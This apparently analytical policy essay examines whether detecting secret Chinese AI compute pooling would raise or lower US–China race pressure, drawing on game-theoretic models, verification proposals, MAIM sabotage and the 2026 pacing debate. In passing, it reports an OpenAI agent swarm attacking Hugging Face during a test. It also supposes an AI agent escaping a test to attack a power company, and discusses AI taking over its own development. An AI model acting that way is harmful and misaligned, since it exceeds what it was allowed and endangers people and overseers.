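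There is then an equilibrium in which the Americans take full precautions as long as they think the chance of a Chinese team is below about 64%. If they are certain there is one, both teams choose a safety level of 0.5. An American planner who always assumes a Chinese team exists would therefore accept a 50% risk of disaster even if there were none.

In this example, detecting a Chinese team raises the risk of disaster and lowers the Americans' expected payoff. Suppose the chance that a Chinese team exists is 20%. If the Americans can't find out, they take full precautions. A hidden Chinese team would lower its safety level only to about 0.91, which would give it a two-thirds chance of winning, and the overall risk of disaster would be about 1%. If both sides always knew whether there was a Chinese team, they would cut their safety levels to 0.5 whenever there was one. The overall risk would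 then be 10%, and the Americans' expected payoff would fall from about 0.93 to 0.88.

The harm comes from both sides knowing that the Americans have discovered the Chinese team, because each then expects the other to cut corners. If the Chinese team didn't suspect it had been discovered, the knowledge could not leave the Americans worse off. Detection would also do some good if the Americans initially thought a Chinese team was 90% likely, because they would already be cutting corners and would stop if they learned there was no such team.

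This is only one example, and the model excludes much of what a government could do after finding a secret project, such as tightening export controls or negotiating. But the example shows that accurately detecting a rival can be worse than remaining unsure about one.

Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a real case that fits this quite well. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990, and its rivals did not race to match it because they didn't know how far behind they were. The United States suspected something and stopped exporting nuclear fuel to South Africa, so suspicion doesn't have to lead to a race.

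### Can a compute cluster look defensive?

Racing might be less provocative if each side could see that the other only wanted to protect itself. The political scientist Robert Jervis studied this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma arises when the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe. For example, a navy that protects British merchant ships can also attack German ones.

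Jervis thought the security dilemma would almost disappear if states could tell defensive weapons from offensive ones and defence was at least as strong as attack. Peaceful states could then recognise each other by the weapons they built, and could agree to ban offensive ones. They would also get some warning of aggression, because an attacker would first have to acquire offensive weapons. A line of forts is close to purely defensive because it can't be used to invade, but most weapons are more ambiguous. Anti-aircraft missiles can only hit planes that come within range, yet Egypt needed them to cover its attack on Israel in 1973.

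A compute cluster is even more ambiguous, since its use is hard to see from outside and can change overnight. A finished model can be ambiguous too, because one that finds software flaws can help people fix or exploit them.

Jervis noted that states become especially alarmed when a rival builds something with no commercial value, because it must be for military use. This reasoning doesn't work well for data centres, because almost any cluster could serve paying customers, and the idle ones in China have ordinary explanations.

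Guarding model files against theft and securing the computers that run power grids are easier to classify as defensive, because they would protect the United States without threatening China much. Both make sense whether or not China has a secret project. But Jervis accepted that if attack has a big enough advantage over defense, even a peaceful state may want offensive weapons, and many supporters of racing expect AGI to give attackers such an advantage.

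He also argued that a state which can survive being cheated doesn't have to respond to every ambiguous sign of danger and can wait to see what its rival does. Americans who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive if the Soviets got ahead, while supporters expected catastrophe. Likewise, if the United States could recover after discovering a secret Chinese pooling project late, the possibility of such a project is a weak reason to race now.

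Jervis's essay also includes a good example of this kind of reasoning done wrong. A 1903 British army memo compared the results of building railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It covered the cases where only Britain built one, only Russia did, and both did, and it favoured building. It omitted the case where neither did. An argument for racing that compares an American victory only with a Chinese one leaves out the same option.

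### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspections are the obvious way for outsiders to learn what a cluster is for. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) explains why states may refuse them even when both sides would gain from an agreement.

Their model comes closer to the question of whether a secret project exists, because the monitoring state doesn't know whether the other side is arming. In each period, the monitored state can invest in a new weapon at a cost of k, with a chance λ of completing it. If it fails, the monitoring state has a chance τ of noticing the attempt. Ignoring the discount on future payoffs, an agreement not to arm can last if

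[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k.

S is what the two states together save by avoiding an arms race or a war. It limits the reward the monitoring state can offer for compliance, which the monitored state loses if it is caught cheating. G is what the monitored state would gain by having the weapon. The left side is therefore the largest expected penalty for cheating, and the right side is the expected benefit.

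Suppose S is 10, G is 50, k is 1 and λ is 10%. The agreement can last if τ is at least 33%. If λ rises to 20%, τ has to be at least 88%. A weapon that a state can build quickly therefore needs much closer monitoring. This makes an agreement on AI harder to sustain, since a government can redirect chips quickly. Coe and Vaynman also expect dual-use technologies to be harder to monitor. Their example is cyber weapons, which are harder to limit than warships because warships are large and look different from civilian ships.

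Inspectors can raise τ, but they may also learn other things. An inspector who checks that a military base has no banned missiles also learns its layout, which would be useful in an attack. So an agreement needs enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that the monitoring state would prefer to break the agreement and use what it has learned. If catching cheating requires more openness than the monitored state can safely allow, no agreement is possible. According to Coe and Vaynman, this is why Iraq obstructed inspectors after 1991 even though it had little left to hide. Their main results still held when they extended the model to two states that can both arm.

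American inspectors in a Chinese data centre might learn which chips China had smuggled in, which military units used the servers, and how to sabotage the cooling. Beijing would therefore have reason to refuse inspections even if it had no secret project, so a refusal would be only weak evidence of one. The problem would be smaller at a civilian data centre with no military customers, where inspectors would find fewer secrets.

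In Coe and Vaynman's model, uncertainty about whether a rival is arming leads to conflict only when the information that would remove it is also useful for an attack. When the information is not useful for an attack, an agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat, because the monitored state can open up until cheating becomes too risky. This changes an earlier result by Debs and Monteiro, who found that uncertainty about a rival's arming was necessary for arming or preventive war.

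Two of Coe and Vaynman's assumptions limit how far the model applies to secret pooling. The first is that the monitored state wants to arm and will do so unless there is an agreement, but whether Beijing wants a secret AGI project is disputed. The second is that the monitoring state sometimes misses an attempt to arm but never sees one that isn't there. With AI chips, such false alarms would probably be common.

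### Pausing and pacing

Two papers from 2026 model when competitors in an AI race would choose to slow down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that pauses moves more slowly but can still win. A state that races has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of AI researchers. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

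The states' choices depend mostly on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. Both pause if it would be bad enough, and both race if it would be less bad and the two states are close. In between, each state may prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will cheat. In another case, the leading state pauses while the other races. The leader thinks it will probably win anyway and doesn't want to risk a catastrophe, while the state behind sees a chance to catch up.

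Roussel and colleagues find that states are more willing to pause when they are less certain that anyone can build superintelligence, because cutting corners may then gain them nothing. The states in this model are uncertain about the technology, but each knows that the other exists and how large the gap between them is. Roussel and colleagues leave uncertainty about the gap to later work.

The case in which only the leader pauses is still useful for thinking about a hidden project. In that case, the leader knows that its rival is racing and pauses anyway. If the United States were in that position, discovering a Chinese project would not be a reason to race. Being in that position would require a comfortable American lead and a government that takes the danger of losing control of AI seriously, and neither is guaranteed.

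*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) deals directly with hidden capability. In its model, two companies choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. When the more advanced company gets ahead of safety research, both face a risk of disaster that would permanently end their profits. The paper is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

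In one version, each company sees its rival's progress only after a fixed delay, so either can race in secret for that long before the other responds. Both keep to the safe pace only if the profits from this head start don't outweigh the added risk of disaster and the race that follows once the other finds out.

Some invented numbers show how much the delay matters. Suppose that developing at full speed raises a company's own profits at a rate of 20% a year and lowers its rival's at 10% a year. Both companies discount future profits at 30% a year, and safety research can keep up with half of full speed. If the yearly risk of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety, their formula gives these limits:

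| Yearly risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | Longest delay at which both can keep to the safe pace |
|---|---|
| 4% | None |
| 6% | 0.9 years |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6.1 years |
| 10% or more | Any delay |

Monitoring matters only when the risk is intermediate. If the risk is low, a company does better by racing even if its rival would notice at once, and if it is high enough, the company does worse by racing even if the rival never notices, because it could destroy its own profits. Joint racing also remains an equilibrium however long detection takes, so good monitoring makes restraint possible but doesn't ensure it.

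This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information could increase the danger. The difference is mostly that their teams choose a safety level once and then the race ends, so they can use information about a rival only to decide how much safety to give up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the companies keep making choices, so each can reward the other for holding back by continuing to hold back itself, but only if it can see what the other is doing. Whether detection helps therefore depends a good deal on whether the United States and China are near the end of the race or still have years to respond to each other.

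In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies know that they have a rival and discover any secret progress after a known delay. The US might discover a secret Chinese project only when it had finished, if ever. That would be an endless delay in the model, and with the numbers above, restraint could then last only if the risk was at least 10% a year and Beijing believed it was that high.

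## Would better detection weaken or strengthen the pressure to race?

Better detection would calm American officials when it found nothing and alarm them when it found something. Its effect on the pressure to race depends largely on how worried they were beforehand. Suppose officials put the chance of secret Chinese pooling at 10%, and their detection methods raise a false alarm in 5% of the cases where there is no project. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

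Out of 1,000 such cases, 100 would involve a real project. Methods that catch 20% of real projects would produce 20 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so an alarm would raise the chance of a project from 10% to about 31% (20 in 65). The other 935 cases would produce no alarm, but 80 of them would involve a missed project, so hearing no alarm would lower the chance only to about 8.6%. Methods that catch 70% would produce 70 correct alarms and the same 45 false ones. An alarm would then raise the chance to about 61%, and hearing none would lower it to about 3.4%.

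Averaged over all 1,000 cases, the estimate stays at 10% however good the methods are, because the rises and falls cancel out. So nobody should expect better detection to make officials less worried on average. But it can change what they do. Suppose that racing pays only when the chance of a project is above 25%, as in the simplest of the earlier examples, and compare an official who starts at 10% with one who starts at 30%:

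| Chance before looking | Real projects caught | Chance after silence | Chance after an alarm | When the official races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 10% | No alarms | Never |
| 10% | 20% | 8.6% | 31% | After an alarm (6.5% of cases) |
| 10% | 70% | 3.4% | 61% | After an alarm (11.5% of cases) |
| 30% | None | 30% | No alarms | Always |
| 30% | 20% | 27% | 63% | Always |
| 30% | 70% | 12% | 86% | After an alarm (24.5% of cases) |

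Better detection makes calmer officials race more often and worried officials much less often. Washington has both kinds, so the overall effect depends on which kind is in charge.

False alarms matter as much as missed projects. If officials caught 70% of projects by treating every large building site as suspicious, they might also raise an alarm in 20% of cases where there was no project. The chance that an alarm pointed to a real project would then be 28%, which is lower than with the methods that catch only 20% of projects.

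Several years without an alarm should be more reassuring than one. If five independent searches each caught 20% of projects and none raised an alarm, the chance that a hidden project exists would fall from 10% to about 4.5%. But real searches aren't independent, since whatever hides a project from the first search will probably hide it from the next four.

### Who would change their mind?

Credible evidence that China is not pooling compute might combine several signs: its big companies keep receiving the chips they pay for, its best-known AI researchers keep publishing, and a well-placed defector has never heard of a national project. This ought to dissuade anyone who wants to race only because China might have a hidden project, but few well-known people hold that view. Harithas would have to postpone his forecast that China will centralise its compute, but he would still want export controls,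 because Beijing could pool the same chips later. Aschenbrenner expected China to mobilise mostly in the open.

Kuiken's case for being first doesn't depend on a secret project, so finding no sign of one wouldn't answer it. He told Axios that AGI seemed to be "the direction that everyone is headed", which is a reason to race against visible rivals. He also didn't want to wait for the intelligence agencies. Evidence that there was no secret project would be most likely to sway members of Congress who haven't decided whether to pay for a crash programme. Good news about Soviet missiles probably had a similarly limited effect in 1961, when it helped the White House restrain a build-up but didn't stop it.

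Evidence that China wasn't pooling its compute would go out of date quickly, because a government can reassign an existing cluster almost at once. Without continued monitoring, the evidence would be a weak guide to what China was doing months later.

Credible evidence of pooling would mostly change the minds of sceptics. Lovely asked for evidence that China was racing and would then have some. Chan would have to reconsider his claim that Chinese policymakers weren't aiming for AGI, unless the project turned out to have another purpose. Many sceptics would probably accept a stronger American response, though not necessarily a race. Someone who already favoured export controls could reasonably ask for tighter ones.

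Discovering a pooled Chinese project might even reassure people who had assumed the worst, because the discovery would probably give some idea of the project's size. The rough estimate for September 2026 is that a pool could have the equivalent of one to two million H100s. If American intelligence found a project with the equivalent of 200,000, a worst-case planner would learn that the danger was real but much smaller than they had planned for. A project close in size to those of the American leaders would be worse news, and in some of the formal models, rivals cut the most corners when they know they are close.

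Ambiguous evidence is probably much more common than either kind of clear evidence. For example, a Chinese state telecom company might move all its customers out of a large data centre and refuse to say why. If this is twice as likely with a secret project as without one, someone who thought the chance of a project was 10% should raise their estimate to 18%, someone at 15% should go to 26%, and someone at 50% should go to 67%. If 25% is the threshold above which racing is worthwhile, only the person who started at 15% would change their decision.

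People would also disagree about what the evidence meant. What looked like pooling might be a company replacing its chips. Anthropic observed in May 2026 that Chinese laboratories seemed to be moving away from open models and keeping their best ones to themselves. A suspicious analyst could take this as a sign of state direction, but the companies also have investors who want to know how they will make money from models they give away. An official who dismisses a real project risks far more blame than one who takes a false alarm seriously, so ambiguous evidence probably adds to race pressure overall, even when it should change very little.

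If China knows the United States is watching, it might also decide that a secret project isn't worth the risk of discovery, or it might hide the project better. US officials would see nothing in either case. If better hiding cut the share of projects they catch from 70% to 20% without their noticing, they would conclude from finding nothing that the chance of a project was 3.4%, when it was really 8.6%. If officials still caught 70% of projects but fear of discovery halved the chance that China started one, the chance of a project after finding nothing would be only 1.6%. Detection could therefore deter projects without ever finding one, and its supporters would struggle to prove that it had worked.

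Views on this would depend on how people think Beijing makes decisions. Harithas imagined a planner who chooses public targets with American reactions in mind. Anyone who finds that planner realistic should expect surveillance to discourage some secret projects, but someone who thinks Beijing would hide a project whatever the consequences has no reason to be reassured. The most important effect of surveillance might be to convince officials in Beijing that a secret project was not worth pursuing. It could also frighten them if they thought the Americans were using it to choose targets for an attack.

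### Secret intelligence, public evidence and inspections

Public evidence is easier to check than classified evidence. Anyone could see what was wrong with the "dark compute" headline because the Chinese ministry and the Top500 both publish their numbers. If the same claim had come from a classified satellite report, people outside the government could only have trusted it or ignored it. But Beijing can shape some of the public evidence.

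Secret intelligence lets Washington respond quietly. If officials learned of a Chinese project from a spy, they could tighten chip controls without telling Beijing why, and Beijing would have no new reason to speed up. In the example of a rival that may not exist, discovering a Chinese team could leave the Americans worse off only if the Chinese knew they had been discovered. But secret intelligence can't calm a public debate, and Congress might well reject a secret report that China had no project.

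Officials also tend to leak alarming findings more than reassuring ones. Officials from several governments told Buckley and Barnes about the Chinese spy ministry's hunt for chips, but an official has much less reason to call a reporter about a search that found nothing. If the public hears about every alarming finding but few of the searches that found nothing, it will overestimate the danger even when each story is accurate.

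The detection discussed so far is one-sided. American satellites and spies might reassure Washington, but they do nothing to reassure Beijing about American laboratories, and they give Beijing nothing in return for holding back. Under mutual verification, each government would accept some limit and let the other check its compliance. This would help most with false alarms, because inspectors could visit a suspicious site and ask what it was for. In the opening example, suppose that inspectors cleared four out of five false alarms and never cleared a real project. With methods that catch 70% of projects, false alarms would fall from 45 to 9 in 1,000 cases, but an alarm that survived inspection would be much more serious, because it would mean an 89% chance of a project.

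Inspectors also need a rule to check. No agreement forbids China from pooling its chips, and American companies already train on clusters larger than any known Chinese one. The two governments would have to agree on a rule that applied to both, such as giving notice of very large training runs or testing models for safety before release. American companies would then have to let foreign inspectors check their data centres too, and many would refuse to expose their trade secrets. Both militaries would worry about Coe and Vaynman's point that inspections can help an attacker.

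### Sabotage as an alternative to racing

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang made the best-known proposal that relies on rivals seeing each other's projects. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. They opposed an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they thought China was more likely to sabotage it than to let the United States build a weapon that could dominate China.

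Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang described a stand-off in which each power holds back from a bid for AI dominance because it expects the other to sabotage the attempt. They called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A state would first spy on its rival's AI projects. It could then use covert cyberattacks to spoil a training run and, if those failed, physically attack the data centres. The three thought the great powers were already in this position, but wanted governments to make the threats clearer. They also wanted to keep advanced chips from terrorists and rogue states, and to build more chips in America.

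The main attraction of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that it doesn't require either country to trust the other. If American spies could find a hidden Chinese project and the United States could stop it, the United States would not have to win a race against it. But the threat of sabotage fails against a project that the spies miss, which is the kind that people worried about secret pooling fear. The threat also gives Beijing a stronger reason to hide its projects.

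False alarms would be more dangerous under MAIM than in a race. With the invented detection rates from the opening example, 45 of every 115 alarms are false even when the methods catch 70% of projects. A government that attacked after every alarm would therefore attack a harmless data centre about 39% of the time, or 69% with the weaker methods. Governments would presumably demand better evidence before bombing anything, but they might be less careful with a cyberattack they thought they could deny.

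As a partial answer, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggested that AI systems might one day inspect a rival's project and confirm that it kept to agreed limits without showing its code to the other side. They treated this idea as speculative, and it would work only at sites that each government was willing to open.

### Checking an agreement on AI

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely separate ways that governments that don't trust each other could check an AI agreement. Some rely on security features built into AI chips or on monitoring devices attached to them, and others rely on people, such as whistleblowers. A cheating state would have to defeat several of them at once. Baker and colleagues thought states could eventually verify compliance this way, but much of the technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been seriously tested.

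Scher and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a much stricter agreement that would ban training above a fixed amount of compute and make owners register all but very small clusters. It is designed mainly to guard against a hidden project. A secret Chinese pool would break the registration rule even before it trained a model, so inspectors would only have to show that the chips existed and were unregistered, not what the chips were used for.

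Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that distributed training may limit how much such monitoring can detect. By Jervis's reasoning, an agreement that caught most large violations could still be worth having, but it would do little to reassure people who expect the first superintelligence to decide everything.

Verification would take time to build even if both governments wanted it, so it is worth starting early, just as worst-case planners want to start early on power stations. Research on tamper-resistant monitoring devices would be useful whether or not China has a secret project, and it wouldn't commit either country to an agreement.

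### The 2026 argument about pacing

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked governments to control the speed of frontier AI development. Much of the argument was about the danger of AI systems taking over AI research and speeding it up, which exists with or without a hidden Chinese project. But a hidden project would matter a good deal to a government that acted on the letter, because that government would be slowing its own companies while a rival kept going.

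The Institute for Progress addressed this problem in its response to the letter, *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. Fist, Khan and colleagues found some evidence of rapid progress towards automated AI research but were unsure how much it would speed up AI or how dangerous it would be. They were also unsure whether pacing would do more good than harm, partly because governments might carry it out badly. They recommended preparations that would be worthwhile even if the danger never appeared.

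If pacing became necessary, they would first define the point at which automated research becomes dangerous. Once companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work and to spreading existing AI. To deal with distrust of China, they recommend faster work on verification technology for "mutually distrustful parties", a longer American lead to allow more time to manage the risks, and diplomacy that keeps an agreement possible. They also rule out measures that would systematically disadvantage more cautious countries. This is a sensible way to plan without knowing what China is doing, though seeking a longer lead may conflict with seeking an agreement.

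Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the idea much more publicity in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that he was convinced because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had, but he didn't ask them to stop training models.

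Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give independent evaluators the same kind of ongoing access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance. Amodei said the steps need not happen strictly in that order, and Anthropic immediately committed to the first.

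The evaluators are meant to make promises checkable, but they would mostly check American ones. An evaluator at Anthropic can see whether Anthropic skips a safety test, but not what happens in Inner Mongolia. Even evaluators inside Alibaba wouldn't see a state project elsewhere, though they might notice if engineers and chips started to disappear from the company.

Amodei's approach to China relies mainly on keeping it behind. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he argued that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he backed limits on chips and chipmaking equipment and stronger protection against model theft. This approach is a reasonable precaution against a hidden project, as Harithas argued, but it also gives Beijing less reason to open its data centres.

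The size of the lead is also a problem for the plan. Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. In May, though, Anthropic put the American lead at only "several months" or more. If American companies took an extra year and Chinese companies didn't slow down at all, China might pass them. Tighter controls might lengthen the lead, and Chinese laboratories would have less to copy if American progress slowed, since they learn partly from American models, but neither would fully solve the problem. A hidden project makes the lead harder to estimate, because outsiders judge it from models they can test.

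In November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and would set speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He again rejected a pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Like Kuiken, Amodei wants the United States to be first, but he thinks it can slow down and still be first.

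### Objections to slowing down

President Trump rejected the September proposal, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, he also opposed global rules that he thought could constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave a more specific reason for staying ahead, telling CNBC that an American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models that hackers were already using in cyberattacks.

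Proof that Beijing wasn't pooling compute would probably not change either man's mind, because China's known laboratories are close enough behind to justify the worry. But a hidden project strengthens one version of their objection. Under Amodei's plan, outsiders inside American companies would be able to confirm an American slowdown, but nobody could confirm a Chinese one. The United States would be giving China reliable information and getting promises in return. This objection is strong against an agreement without verification, but weaker against safety work that American companies need anyway.

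In his essay, Amodei asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the machines to make them. Beijing dismissed his plan as a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*), and Global Times saw it as an attempt to protect an American monopoly, according to Alberto. Even a government with no secret project would dislike the plan, because it would certainly slow China down but would slow the United States only if American companies kept their word. An American who fears secret pooling might still take Beijing's objection as a sign that China has something to hide.

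Some critics doubt the danger that both sides of the American debate take for granted. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei has mostly asserted, rather than demonstrated, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He asks what China would be leading in, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when energy, manufacturing and alliances also matter. Better detection can't resolve these questions. If Bauschard is right, even a confirmed Chinese project might not justify a race. But someone who thinks a small lead would be decisive will worry about even a very small chance that China gains one.

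### The US–China dialogue

The American and Chinese governments talk about AI, but not about hidden compute. Their officials met in Geneva to discuss AI in May 2024. In September 2026, during trade talks in the United States, they held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). On 25 September, during Xi's state visit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. China confirmed both the next day but called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported that both governments described the dialogue's purpose as exchanging views on risks and benefits, and promised another exchange in or by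 November.

The incident channel would mostly deal with accidents. Paul Triolo, the China analyst whom the Commission quoted in 2024, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely reason to use it. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. Chan expected them to focus on physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

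A channel like this could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If a Chinese AI agent escaped from a test and attacked an American power company, a quick message from Beijing might stop Washington from treating the attack as an act of war. But the channel would reveal little about secret projects. Either government would have a strong reason not to report an accident at a secret laboratory, because the report would reveal that the laboratory existed.

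Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thought the relationship might not support much more than these limited results. China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder. He still thought the talks could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. Triolo added that the channel's survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information, which is much the same problem inspectors would face.

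Before the November summit, Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways of testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. Sharing test methods might indirectly help with verification, because two governments that measure danger the same way could more easily agree on a limit. Neither government has said publicly that the agenda includes counting chips or visiting data centres.

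Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described no way of checking this, and outsiders would struggle to do so because a missile looks the same whether a person or a program chose its target. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. AsiaOne's account doesn't mention a separate round of the AI dialogue.

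Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department issued its new limits on renting advanced chips remotely, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The United States was therefore talking to China about accidents while trying to reduce the compute China could use. The two policies are compatible, but the new limits give China another reason to keep its chip supplies secret. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and they still have to settle a tariff truce.
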